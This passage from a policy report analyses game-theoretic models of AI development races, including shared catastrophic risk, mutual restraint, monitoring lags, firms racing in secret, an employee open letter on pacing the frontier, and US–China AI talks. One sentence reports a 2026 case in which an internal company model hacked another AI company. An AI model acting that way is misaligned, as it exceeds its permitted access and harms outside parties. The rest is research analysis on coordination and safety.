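The students behaved much as the theory predicts. When they had rivals, they invested far earlier, and the difference between the two conditions was no longer statistically significant. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time, and the student with the highest cost won less than 5 percent of the time. When the student with the second-lowest cost won instead, the median gap between that student's cost and the lowest was only 2.5, compared with an average gap of 7.5. Anderson and colleagues report the same main effects in the version published in 2010.

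The details fit less well. Students with higher costs should have accepted smaller margins, but most seem to have added roughly the same amount to their cost, whatever it was. This rule cost them less than a cent a round compared with the best strategy. The students also cut their margins over time. In rounds where the project's value rose high enough for almost everyone to invest, their margins started at about 7 or 8 points and fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round. The starting margins were already close to the equilibrium for people who use such a rule, so experience made the students race harder than they would in that equilibrium.

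The experiment is good evidence that people give up the benefits of waiting when they fear a rival. It does not test whether leaders and followers end up with equal earnings, since the losers got nothing and students with low costs could expect to earn more. The students also learned who had invested, and when, only after each round, so nobody could hold back in the hope that the others would see it and do the same.

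## Does a danger shared by all slow the race?

In the races described so far, a loser misses the prize but suffers no other harm. But a laboratory that released an engineered virus, or an AI system it could not control, might harm its rivals as badly as itself. If the shared disaster were large enough, fear of it might restrain everyone, as the fear of nuclear war has discouraged nuclear attacks. Models of AI races reach different conclusions about this, mainly because their assumptions differ about what a rival will do if one competitor holds back.

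### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all the cognitive work people do. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the system is safe and worth V. The leader then keeps a share 1 − S of that value and the follower gets S. Otherwise, the system causes a global disaster that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

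Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

As in the adoption race, each player then deploys at that point for fear that the other will.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything (own illustration). If the system is worth 25 and each player loses 100 in a disaster, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. Each player therefore tries to lead, although neither would lose anything if both held back. If each player instead loses 1,000 in a disaster, the leader expects to lose 190 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 10.

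The table shows how valuable the system must be for a player to deploy it out of fear of its rival, for the leader to break even, and for the two players to break even together.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Player deploys out of fear | Leader breaks even | Both together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

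Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect it to leave them worse off. A worse disaster widens the range without delaying anyone. If the winner takes everything, the range exists however small the disaster is. If the loser gets a share, Tan's two thresholds imply that the range exists only if D exceeds S·I/[(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. The paper gives a different condition, which does not follow from those thresholds.

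Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account because a state that holds back survives as long as its rival does too. Waiting is then worth zero, not −(1 − π)D, so D no longer cancels out when a state compares striking first with waiting. With the same numbers, a state would strike first only if victory were worth more than 37.5, or 262.5 if war were ten times as destructive.

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, because D cancels out even when players' estimate of it rises. But players might also learn from such a disaster that their systems are less safe than they thought. That would lower their estimate of π, which does not cancel out. If the estimate fell from 80 to 50 percent, the value at which they deploy would rise from 12.5 to 20 (own illustration).

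The cancellation also requires the chance of disaster to be the same whoever deploys. Suppose a player believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent (own illustration). If a disaster means a loss of 100, deploying first reduces the expected loss by 10, which is enough to offset the whole cost of deployment. The player would then deploy a system worth almost nothing to stop its rival from deploying first. Tan calls this reduction in expected loss the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, and both players can believe their own system is the safer one.

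A large disaster can instead slow a player whose rival is clearly behind. Tan assumes that systems become safer as researchers spend more time on them. Suppose the rival cannot deploy for another year, by which time the chance of disaster will have fallen from 20 to 17 percent (own illustration). If a disaster means a loss of 100, the player's expected net loss is 10 if it leads now and 17 if it waits and the rival wins. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, those figures become 190 and 170, so the player waits even if that lets the rival win. Tan also argues that reliable monitoring can calm a race while the rival is far from ready. Once the leader is close to deploying, however, the same monitoring may prompt a laggard to rush out an unsafe system.

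### Making the winner pay or share

One of Tan's remedies is to make the deployer privately liable. Players would have to put money in a catastrophe bond or escrow account beforehand, and would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower pays nothing, so this cost does not cancel out. In Tan's winner-takes-all case, a liability of 2D raises the deployment threshold to the point where the two players together break even.

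This "double liability rule" fits the proposed bond poorly. Under Tan's formula, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas the leader loses the bond whenever the certificate is missing. A penalty that is certain can be much smaller. If a disaster costs 100 and has a 20 percent chance, a bond of 40 would have the same effect as a conditional liability of 200 (own illustration).

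Even so, Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a bond large enough to cover global ruin. Bonds are more practical for severe but survivable accidents, and even a bond too small to cover the damage raises the threshold somewhat. They also require a holder who can refuse to return the money. A court can do that to a company, but no existing court could reliably do it to the United States or China.

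The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example with a disaster costing 100, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the system's value raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. If a disaster costs 1,000, the loser's share must be about 49 percent to raise the threshold to the joint break-even point. With an equal split, neither player wants to lead, whatever the system's value, because the leader alone bears the cost of deployment.

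Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the gains from AGI after someone has built it. But the winner would have to pay just when it no longer needs the loser's cooperation. If AGI gave its owner the overwhelming power that Tan assumes, the loser could not enforce the agreement, and a rival that foresaw this would keep racing. Companies could make the promise more credible by exchanging shares in advance, but this too works only if the winner remains subject to the law.

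### When restraint can be mutual

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less on safety. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

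Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent (own illustration). The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If c is below 20, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is above 20, a country does best to hold back as long as its rival does. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. In general, mutual restraint is stable when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from jumping ahead.

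Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. The case for such a race assumes that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, but in their view these assumptions also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

In the right-hand column of the table, c appears in both rows, so it cancels out. If the rival is going to accelerate anyway, accelerating is better by 20 however terrible the danger. Tan found the same cancellation, so both models give the same result for a player that is sure its rival will race. They differ in whether they assume it will. Tan describes the model by Abraham and colleagues as one in which countries decide before a race begins, whereas in Tan's own model the race is under way and the rival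 accelerates by default.

A player is seldom certain whether its rival will hold back. A country in the table should hold back if the chance that its rival will do so exceeds 20/c (own illustration). That threshold is 80 percent when c is 25, but only 10 percent when c is 200. Tan's example gives a similar result if the player allows for some chance that the rival will deploy only if the player does. With a system worth 25, that chance must exceed 50 percent if a disaster means a loss of 100, but only 5 percent if it means a loss of 1,000. A greater shared danger therefore reduces how much trust a player needs to hold back, but a player with no trust at all will not hold back however great the danger is.

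The argument that "if we don't build it, they will" assumes that trusting a rival to stop would be a mistake. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, disputes the argument. Whether the argument holds depends on why the rival is racing. A rival that wants AGI for its own sake will continue whatever others do, but one racing mainly out of fear might stop if it believed that others would.

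Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn returns from ordinary AI progress while AGI remains out of reach. Suppose c is only 10, too low to sustain restraint in a single decision, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round (own illustration). If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is still stable when the baseline pace earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating. Countries therefore have less reason to race towards a distant AGI if racing lowers their returns in the meantime.

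### When one side's restraint reduces the danger

In the cases considered so far, restraint has been useless unless the rival joins in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models a moratorium on superintelligence in which a state can reduce the danger alone. Each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing state wins, there is no catastrophe.

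The outcome depends on the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and technological uncertainty. The cost of losing control, C, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The table is this report's own illustration and applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and technological uncertainty is low. In the right-hand column, the stronger state would win 88 percent of the time if both states chose the same policy.

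| Outcome | Equal rivals | One clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The prospect of a large enough catastrophe can thus make a state pause even if it is sure its rival will race, because a pausing state might still win. Between equal rivals, it wins about 18 percent of the time against a racing state, which reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If a pausing state could not win, the risk would be the same whether it paused or raced, and the harm from a catastrophe would again cancel out of its decision. The paper's "moratorium" is therefore closer to developing superintelligence slowly and safely than to stopping work on it.

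Greater technological uncertainty favours pausing, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. If the model's uncertainty parameter rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the lower threshold for equal rivals falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and the upper one from 8.9 to 2.2 (own illustration). Both thresholds also fall when winning brings a smaller advantage.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to its main rival.

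### How much care to take, and what rivals know

An earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), also lets each team reduce the danger by its own choices. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

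In this model, making the disaster worse has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose success is worth 100, while losing to a rival and suffering a disaster are both worth 0, so e is 1 (own illustration). If the disaster is worth −100, losing to a rival is halfway between success and disaster, and e falls to 0.5. The table shows the resulting probability of disaster when capability varies between 0 and 1.

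| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A worse disaster makes teams more careful in every case. The harm does not cancel out of a team's decision, because each team chooses how dangerous its own system would be if it won.

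The table also shows that information can raise the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close does the same to stay ahead. Most of the increase in danger in these examples comes from teams learning their own capability. When enmity is 0.5, learning about rivals as well makes disaster less likely, because a team that finds it has a large lead can be careful and still stay ahead.

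Some monitoring can still be useful. Abraham and colleagues argue that countries need ways to verify that others are holding back. If inspectors could confirm that a laboratory is following its safety rules without revealing how close it is to success, they would help build trust and give its rivals less reason to hurry.

### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to a shared danger comes from research on climate change. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if avoiding a climate threshold is valuable enough, the threat of crossing it is enough to enforce an agreement. A country that knows its own emissions would push the world past the threshold has a selfish reason to cut them, as long as others do their part.

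Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The students proposed targets and made non-binding pledges before choosing their contributions.

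The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a number drawn at random from a known range around 150. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip within it reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the student contributing it. An expensive chip costs the student €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so it is worth contributing. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth €0.75 and the student would rather keep the money. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range was wider than 15.8 chips.

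| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more chip in reducing risk | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. Yet the students would have been better off cooperating even with the widest range. If all ten had contributed every chip, each would have spent €11, received €10 back and avoided the €15 loss (own illustration).

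An earlier experiment on a different kind of uncertainty, Barrett and Dannenberg's (2012) *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that people still cooperated when they did not know how bad the disaster would be, but not when they did not know where the threshold lay. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, because it produces more cooperation, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

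These results suggest that people developing a dangerous technology would find it easier to hold back from a clearly defined limit than from a vague danger. The prospect of a worse disaster could also help. In the 2014 experiment, a loss of €95 or more would in theory have made cooperation stable even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips (this report's own illustration), though Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this.

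But a technology race is harder to restrain than the climate game. A student who contributed nothing could save at most €11 and gained no power over the others, whereas the winner of a race may gain a great deal. The students' contributions also added up, so nine students could make up for most of what a tenth failed to give, but one developer that goes ahead can cause the disaster however careful the others are.

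Recent experiments have added a prize for winning but left out the shared danger. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances by 1 step a round if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it does not. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes the prize. Unsafe development increases only the company's own risk of a setback. In a related experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely can expect to earn 59 each. Two who never do can expect 68 each before allowing for setbacks, so unsafe development leaves both worse off if the risk of a setback is above about 13 percent. Players who fell behind were more likely to take that risk. They could have avoided it by developing safely, so the experiment cannot show whether people disregard a danger that a rival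 might impose on them anyway.

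## When rivals can hold back together at a safety threshold

The models of shared danger described so far mostly give each rival a single decision, to go ahead or hold back. Real developers can change speed many times and watch each other, so each can make its restraint depend on its rival's. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them.

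At every moment, each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, as researchers learn to control more capable systems. A disaster can happen only once the more capable firm passes the safety level, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk either stays constant or grows as the leader moves further ahead of safety.

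A firm's profit rises at a rate a with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate b with its rival's. The interest rate is r. Because the hazard may change over time, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing forever from the safety level worth as much as it is under the actual hazard.

If both firms slow from full speed to g, they avoid the danger entirely. Each gives up (1 − g)(a − b) of profit growth, because it makes less progress but also loses less to its rival's progress. A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)a. These two amounts are the boundaries between the possible cases.

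| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | They race, and level firms cannot keep pacing forever |
| From (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)a | They can pace, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in the low-hazard case, racing forever is the only outcome for firms that are level with safety and discount the future heavily enough.

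In one of their examples, a is 2, b is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 is between them. One firm is exactly at the safety level and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows down, the rival catches up. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing after that, it races, because slowing down would earn it 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit over the whole future, against 0.3448 from racing throughout. But if it expects the rival to pace after catching up, it slows down, because that would be worth about 0.370 (own illustration).

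Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so the harm affects its decision, whereas in Tan's model the harm cancelled out. The leader gains only until the rival catches up, because if one firm slows alone when the two are tied, the other still pushes the frontier past the safety threshold.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 is then high enough to rule out permanent racing (own illustration). But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance from safety, the racing equilibrium can survive however fast safety advances, because a racing leader would take a long time to get far enough from safety to be in much danger.

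Stopping at the threshold is also easier than returning to it. Suppose the two firms are level with each other but have already gone past safety, with a constant hazard of 0.9 (own illustration). They could pause until safety caught up, but they would lose growth and remain in danger while they waited. They would pause only if they were less than about 0.06 past safety, which corresponds to a pause of 0.12 time units. If they were further past it, both would rather keep racing, even though they would have been willing to pace if they had never crossed.

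The firms can support pacing if each threatens to race forever should the other ever speed up. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing and the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)a. Above that level the threat would not be credible, because a firm might do better by slowing down than by carrying it out.

### When a rival can race in secret

A threat to retaliate is less effective if the other firm can hide what it is doing. AI companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a monitoring lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival, earns no profit and poses no danger. A firm that starts racing in secret can build up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

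Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9, with the other numbers unchanged (own illustration). Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40. Racing in secret against a rival that paces until it finds out is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9

The first term is what the firm earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns once both are racing. Cheating is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.395 with a lag of 0.5, and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Pacing is sustainable only if the lag is below about 0.61. At that lag, the cheating firm's lead would raise its profit 36 percent above what it would earn if the two firms were level.

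The next table shows how the longest tolerable lag depends on the danger (own illustration).

| Constant hazard | Value of racing openly | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit |

The time unit has no fixed length, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many months a real lag could last. They show that fast monitoring matters most when the danger is moderate. Firms that see only slightly more danger than the lower cutoff will pace only if they can catch each other almost at once, while firms that see great danger would pace without any monitoring.

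An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models would shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, which tests AI models. In the middle range of hazards, a firm can gain from giving such an evaluator access, because its rival then has less reason to fear a secret race.

The assumption that a hidden model is harmless is doubtful. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a July 2026 case in which an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. If hidden models are dangerous from the start, racing in secret is less attractive than that assumption implies, because disaster may come before the profits. But a secret race that did happen would be more dangerous, and nobody outside the firm would know to prepare.

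### When stopping is final

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), published two months earlier, each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops, and it can never start again. Only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. They keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier always ends up between two points. The lower point is where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress. The upper point is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to go no further. At the upper point, a little more progress adds no more to profit, in proportion, than it adds to the chance of losing everything. Either firm can safely stop there, because the other will see it and, with nobody left to race, will stop too.

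The two limits can be close together. In one example, two firms sell the same product and progress lowers their production costs. The limits are 0.511 and 0.588, so the more advanced firm stops after its costs have fallen by 40 to 44 percent.

Even so, both firms may go further than either would like. Suppose each unit of progress adds 0.5 to a firm's profit and takes 0.25 from its rival's, and the hazard rises as the frontier advances (own illustration). Each firm stops when the hazard reaches 0.5. If they could agree on a common stopping point, they would choose a hazard of 0.25, because they would count the harm that each firm's progress does to the other.

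Delays in noticing a stop can make this much worse. Fudenberg and Koh study an example with the same profit rates, a constant hazard of 1 and an interest rate of 0.1. The outcome is worth 10 to each firm if both stop immediately, but only about 1.18 if both race forever. Yet racing forever is also an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 time units on average to notice that its rival has stopped, because the firm that stopped first would lose ground and remain in danger all that time. With shorter delays, both firms always stop eventually, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

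A delay of 15 units is very long when a race would end in disaster after one unit on average. So even poor monitoring would be enough if the firms were sure that their rival wanted to avoid disaster.

### Trust, and news that arrives too fast

Monitoring has to be much better if each firm suspects its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh define trust as the chance that the rival is rational, meaning it would stop if stopping were in its interest. They find three levels.

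If firms have little trust that their rival is rational, both race until the disaster happens. With medium trust, two rational firms might both stop immediately or both race forever, and neither is willing to stop first. With high trust, a rational firm would be willing to stop first, which makes endless racing unlikely. If the odds that the rival is rational are twice the minimum for high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 25 percent (own illustration).

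Faster detection has opposite effects on stopping together and stopping first. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example (own illustration).

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Fast detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it can weaken an agreement to stop on the same day, since each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If that proof takes a long time to get, waiting for it means spending longer in danger, so a firm would rather trust its rival and stop as agreed. Faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, so both firms may keep racing until they have proof.

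In one example, a firm thinks its rival is 8.3 percent likely to be rational. If the average delay is more than about 2.3, the two can stop together. If better monitoring cuts the delay to between 0.56 and 2.3, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. Below 0.56, the firm is willing to stop first. The percentages in this example are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Real firms might need far more trust.

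A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if the firms were relying on an agreed date. An inspector could reduce that risk by confirming that both firms are ready and stopping them at the same moment, so that neither can wait and see. If monitoring becomes fast enough, the firms no longer need an agreed date.

### What the two papers assume

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends once both firms stop, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it continues until safety catches up. If the danger is permanent, a firm already facing a lot of it has less to lose by adding more. In an extension of their July model, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm should then stop when the proportional gain from progress is no larger than the rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the interest rate and the hazard. Suppose progress raises profit at a proportional rate of 0.3 and the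 hazard at a rate of 0.1, and the interest rate is 0.1 (own illustration). If the hazard is 0.1, the firm stops, because 0.1/0.2 is 0.5, which is more than 0.3. If the hazard is already 0.4, the firm goes on, because 0.1/0.5 is only 0.2. Under this rule, even a severe danger may not stop a race if it is no longer growing.

If firms could restart after stopping, the July paper's upper limit would no longer hold. They might race past that limit because each feared the other would resume, or stop well before it because each threatened to resume if the other did not stop.

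Both papers model two firms, but several companies in the United States and China are developing advanced AI. The argument for the upper limit extends to any number of firms that can see each other perfectly, since each one that stops leaves fewer to race. But trust is harder to maintain with more firms. If a firm has three rivals and each is independently 80 percent likely to stop, the chance that all three will stop is only 51 percent (own illustration).

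*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* treats the speed of safety progress as outside anyone's control. In practice, firms decide how much to spend on safety research, and they may spend too little because rivals who did not pay for a discovery can also benefit from it. Safety progress may also depend on capability. Researchers use advanced models to study advanced models, so slowing the frontier could also slow safety research, which would make pacing less useful than the model suggests.

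The firms also know how large the hazard is and where the safety level lies. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, two firms that agree on a hazard of 0.9 can pace. If one of them believes the hazard is 0.4, it expects to earn 0.417 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so it races even if its rival holds back (own illustration). The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment had no such disagreement, but most of their groups still failed to prevent the loss when they did not know exactly where the threshold was.

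In the model, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, so they may be less cautious than real firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider harm would find it easier to pace. They also think their results might apply to the United States and China, but governments care about military power as well as income, and neither paper quantifies that concern.

### Building the means to slow down before anyone needs them

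The models suggest that actors who may want to slow down later should build monitoring now. If they wait until the danger is obvious, they may cross the safety threshold before the monitoring is ready, and firms that are well past it may no longer want to stop.

The earlier rule for a defence that takes time to build also applies to a verification system. Suppose the system costs $1 billion and takes two years to build, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the hazard rate for governments coming to need it is 20 percent a year (own illustration). They should start now if a year without it, once they need it, would cost more than about $170 million. The cost could easily be far higher if the alternative is an uncontrolled race or a crude shutdown of data centres.

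Employees of the leading AI companies made a similar case in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They warned that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

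As thezvi stresses, the letter is a request for preparation, not for a slowdown now, so people who disagreed about whether AI was already too dangerous could both sign it. Preparing keeps the option of a slowdown open with fairly little effort, much as crypto agility keeps options open for an agency that has not yet switched its encryption. The risk is that nobody ever uses the option, even if everyone supports having it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for playing down the danger and for implying that ordinary security measures could contain a superintelligent system.

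The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, and Fudenberg and Koh cite 1,386 in September. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief executive of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. In an early count, signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The letter therefore shows that many senior people want the option to slow down, but not that most employees do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's July model, a public list of names could increase trust, although signing requires little sacrifice compared with stopping.

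AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes what such tools might look like in *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the letter. The group proposes four ways for the US government to pace domestic companies.

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers, for example | That none goes to improving frontier models |
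| Minimum shares of computing power | Use perhaps 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How companies divide their computing power |
| Older models for research | Use only models trained at least nine months ago, for example, to help with AI research | Which models researchers use, and for what |
| Limit on risk | Keep the estimated risk of an existential disaster below a set level | How dangerous each company's work is |

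AI Futures Project would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. Auditors would otherwise have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, which is often impossible. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and hand the results to its competitors.

The group prefers a limit on risk if the government can make one work, because it would let companies advance whenever they could do so safely. Its illustrative limit is about 1 percent a month for each company. By this report's calculation, that adds up to a 42 percent chance of disaster for three companies over 18 months, close to the group's own figure of around 40 percent. The group's figure for full speed is 75 percent. All of these numbers are guesses, and a rule based on them would give companies a strong reason to argue for lower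 estimates. Auditors can measure shares of computing power much more reliably than risk.

The AI Futures Project says the government could order a pause today with almost no preparation, but preparation would make pacing less burdensome and more effective. It recommends testing the rules at a small scale, starting with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent. It also wants the government and companies to agree in advance on who the auditors will be and what they may see.

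International agreements need more preparation because a state can tamper with its own data centres or build secret ones. Inspectors might need devices on the network cables that show whether chips are training a model or running one for customers. If nobody has developed these devices by the time governments want to slow down, each country might have to turn off most of its advanced chips. Ending an agreement also becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, because unused computing power builds up and could make a very fast race possible afterwards.

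The group's members disagree about whether companies should start pacing aggressively now, but they agree that companies should start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They also agree that the government should begin moderate pacing now so that officials learn how to do it. The pilot plant in the filter-factory example served the same purpose.

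### What the United States and China have agreed

The letter asked for international tools, and two months later the United States and China agreed to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. They are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel to communicate about incidents.

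A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), a national-security publication, notes that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. It would not slow either country's AI development. The commentary classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid misunderstandings, and compares it to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. American officials used that hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and it eventually led to permanent centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that another such agreement required.

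According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, while continuing to compete.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. It also cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same trip, Trump said that the United States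 opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these steps shortens the monitoring lag that matters for pacing. Through an incident channel, the US or China can choose to tell the other that something has gone wrong at home, but neither learns how fast the other's companies are advancing. Exchanging test methods could be more useful in the long run, because two governments that measure capability the same way could later agree on a level at which to slow down. The talks may also build some trust, but a government that never intended to stop could take part just as easily.

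### How large a lead permits a slowdown

Without an agreement, the United States could slow down alone as long as its companies stayed ahead. How long that would be depends on how far behind Chinese companies are and how much of their progress comes from the United States. Chinese companies learn from published research, sometimes from stolen secrets, and through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

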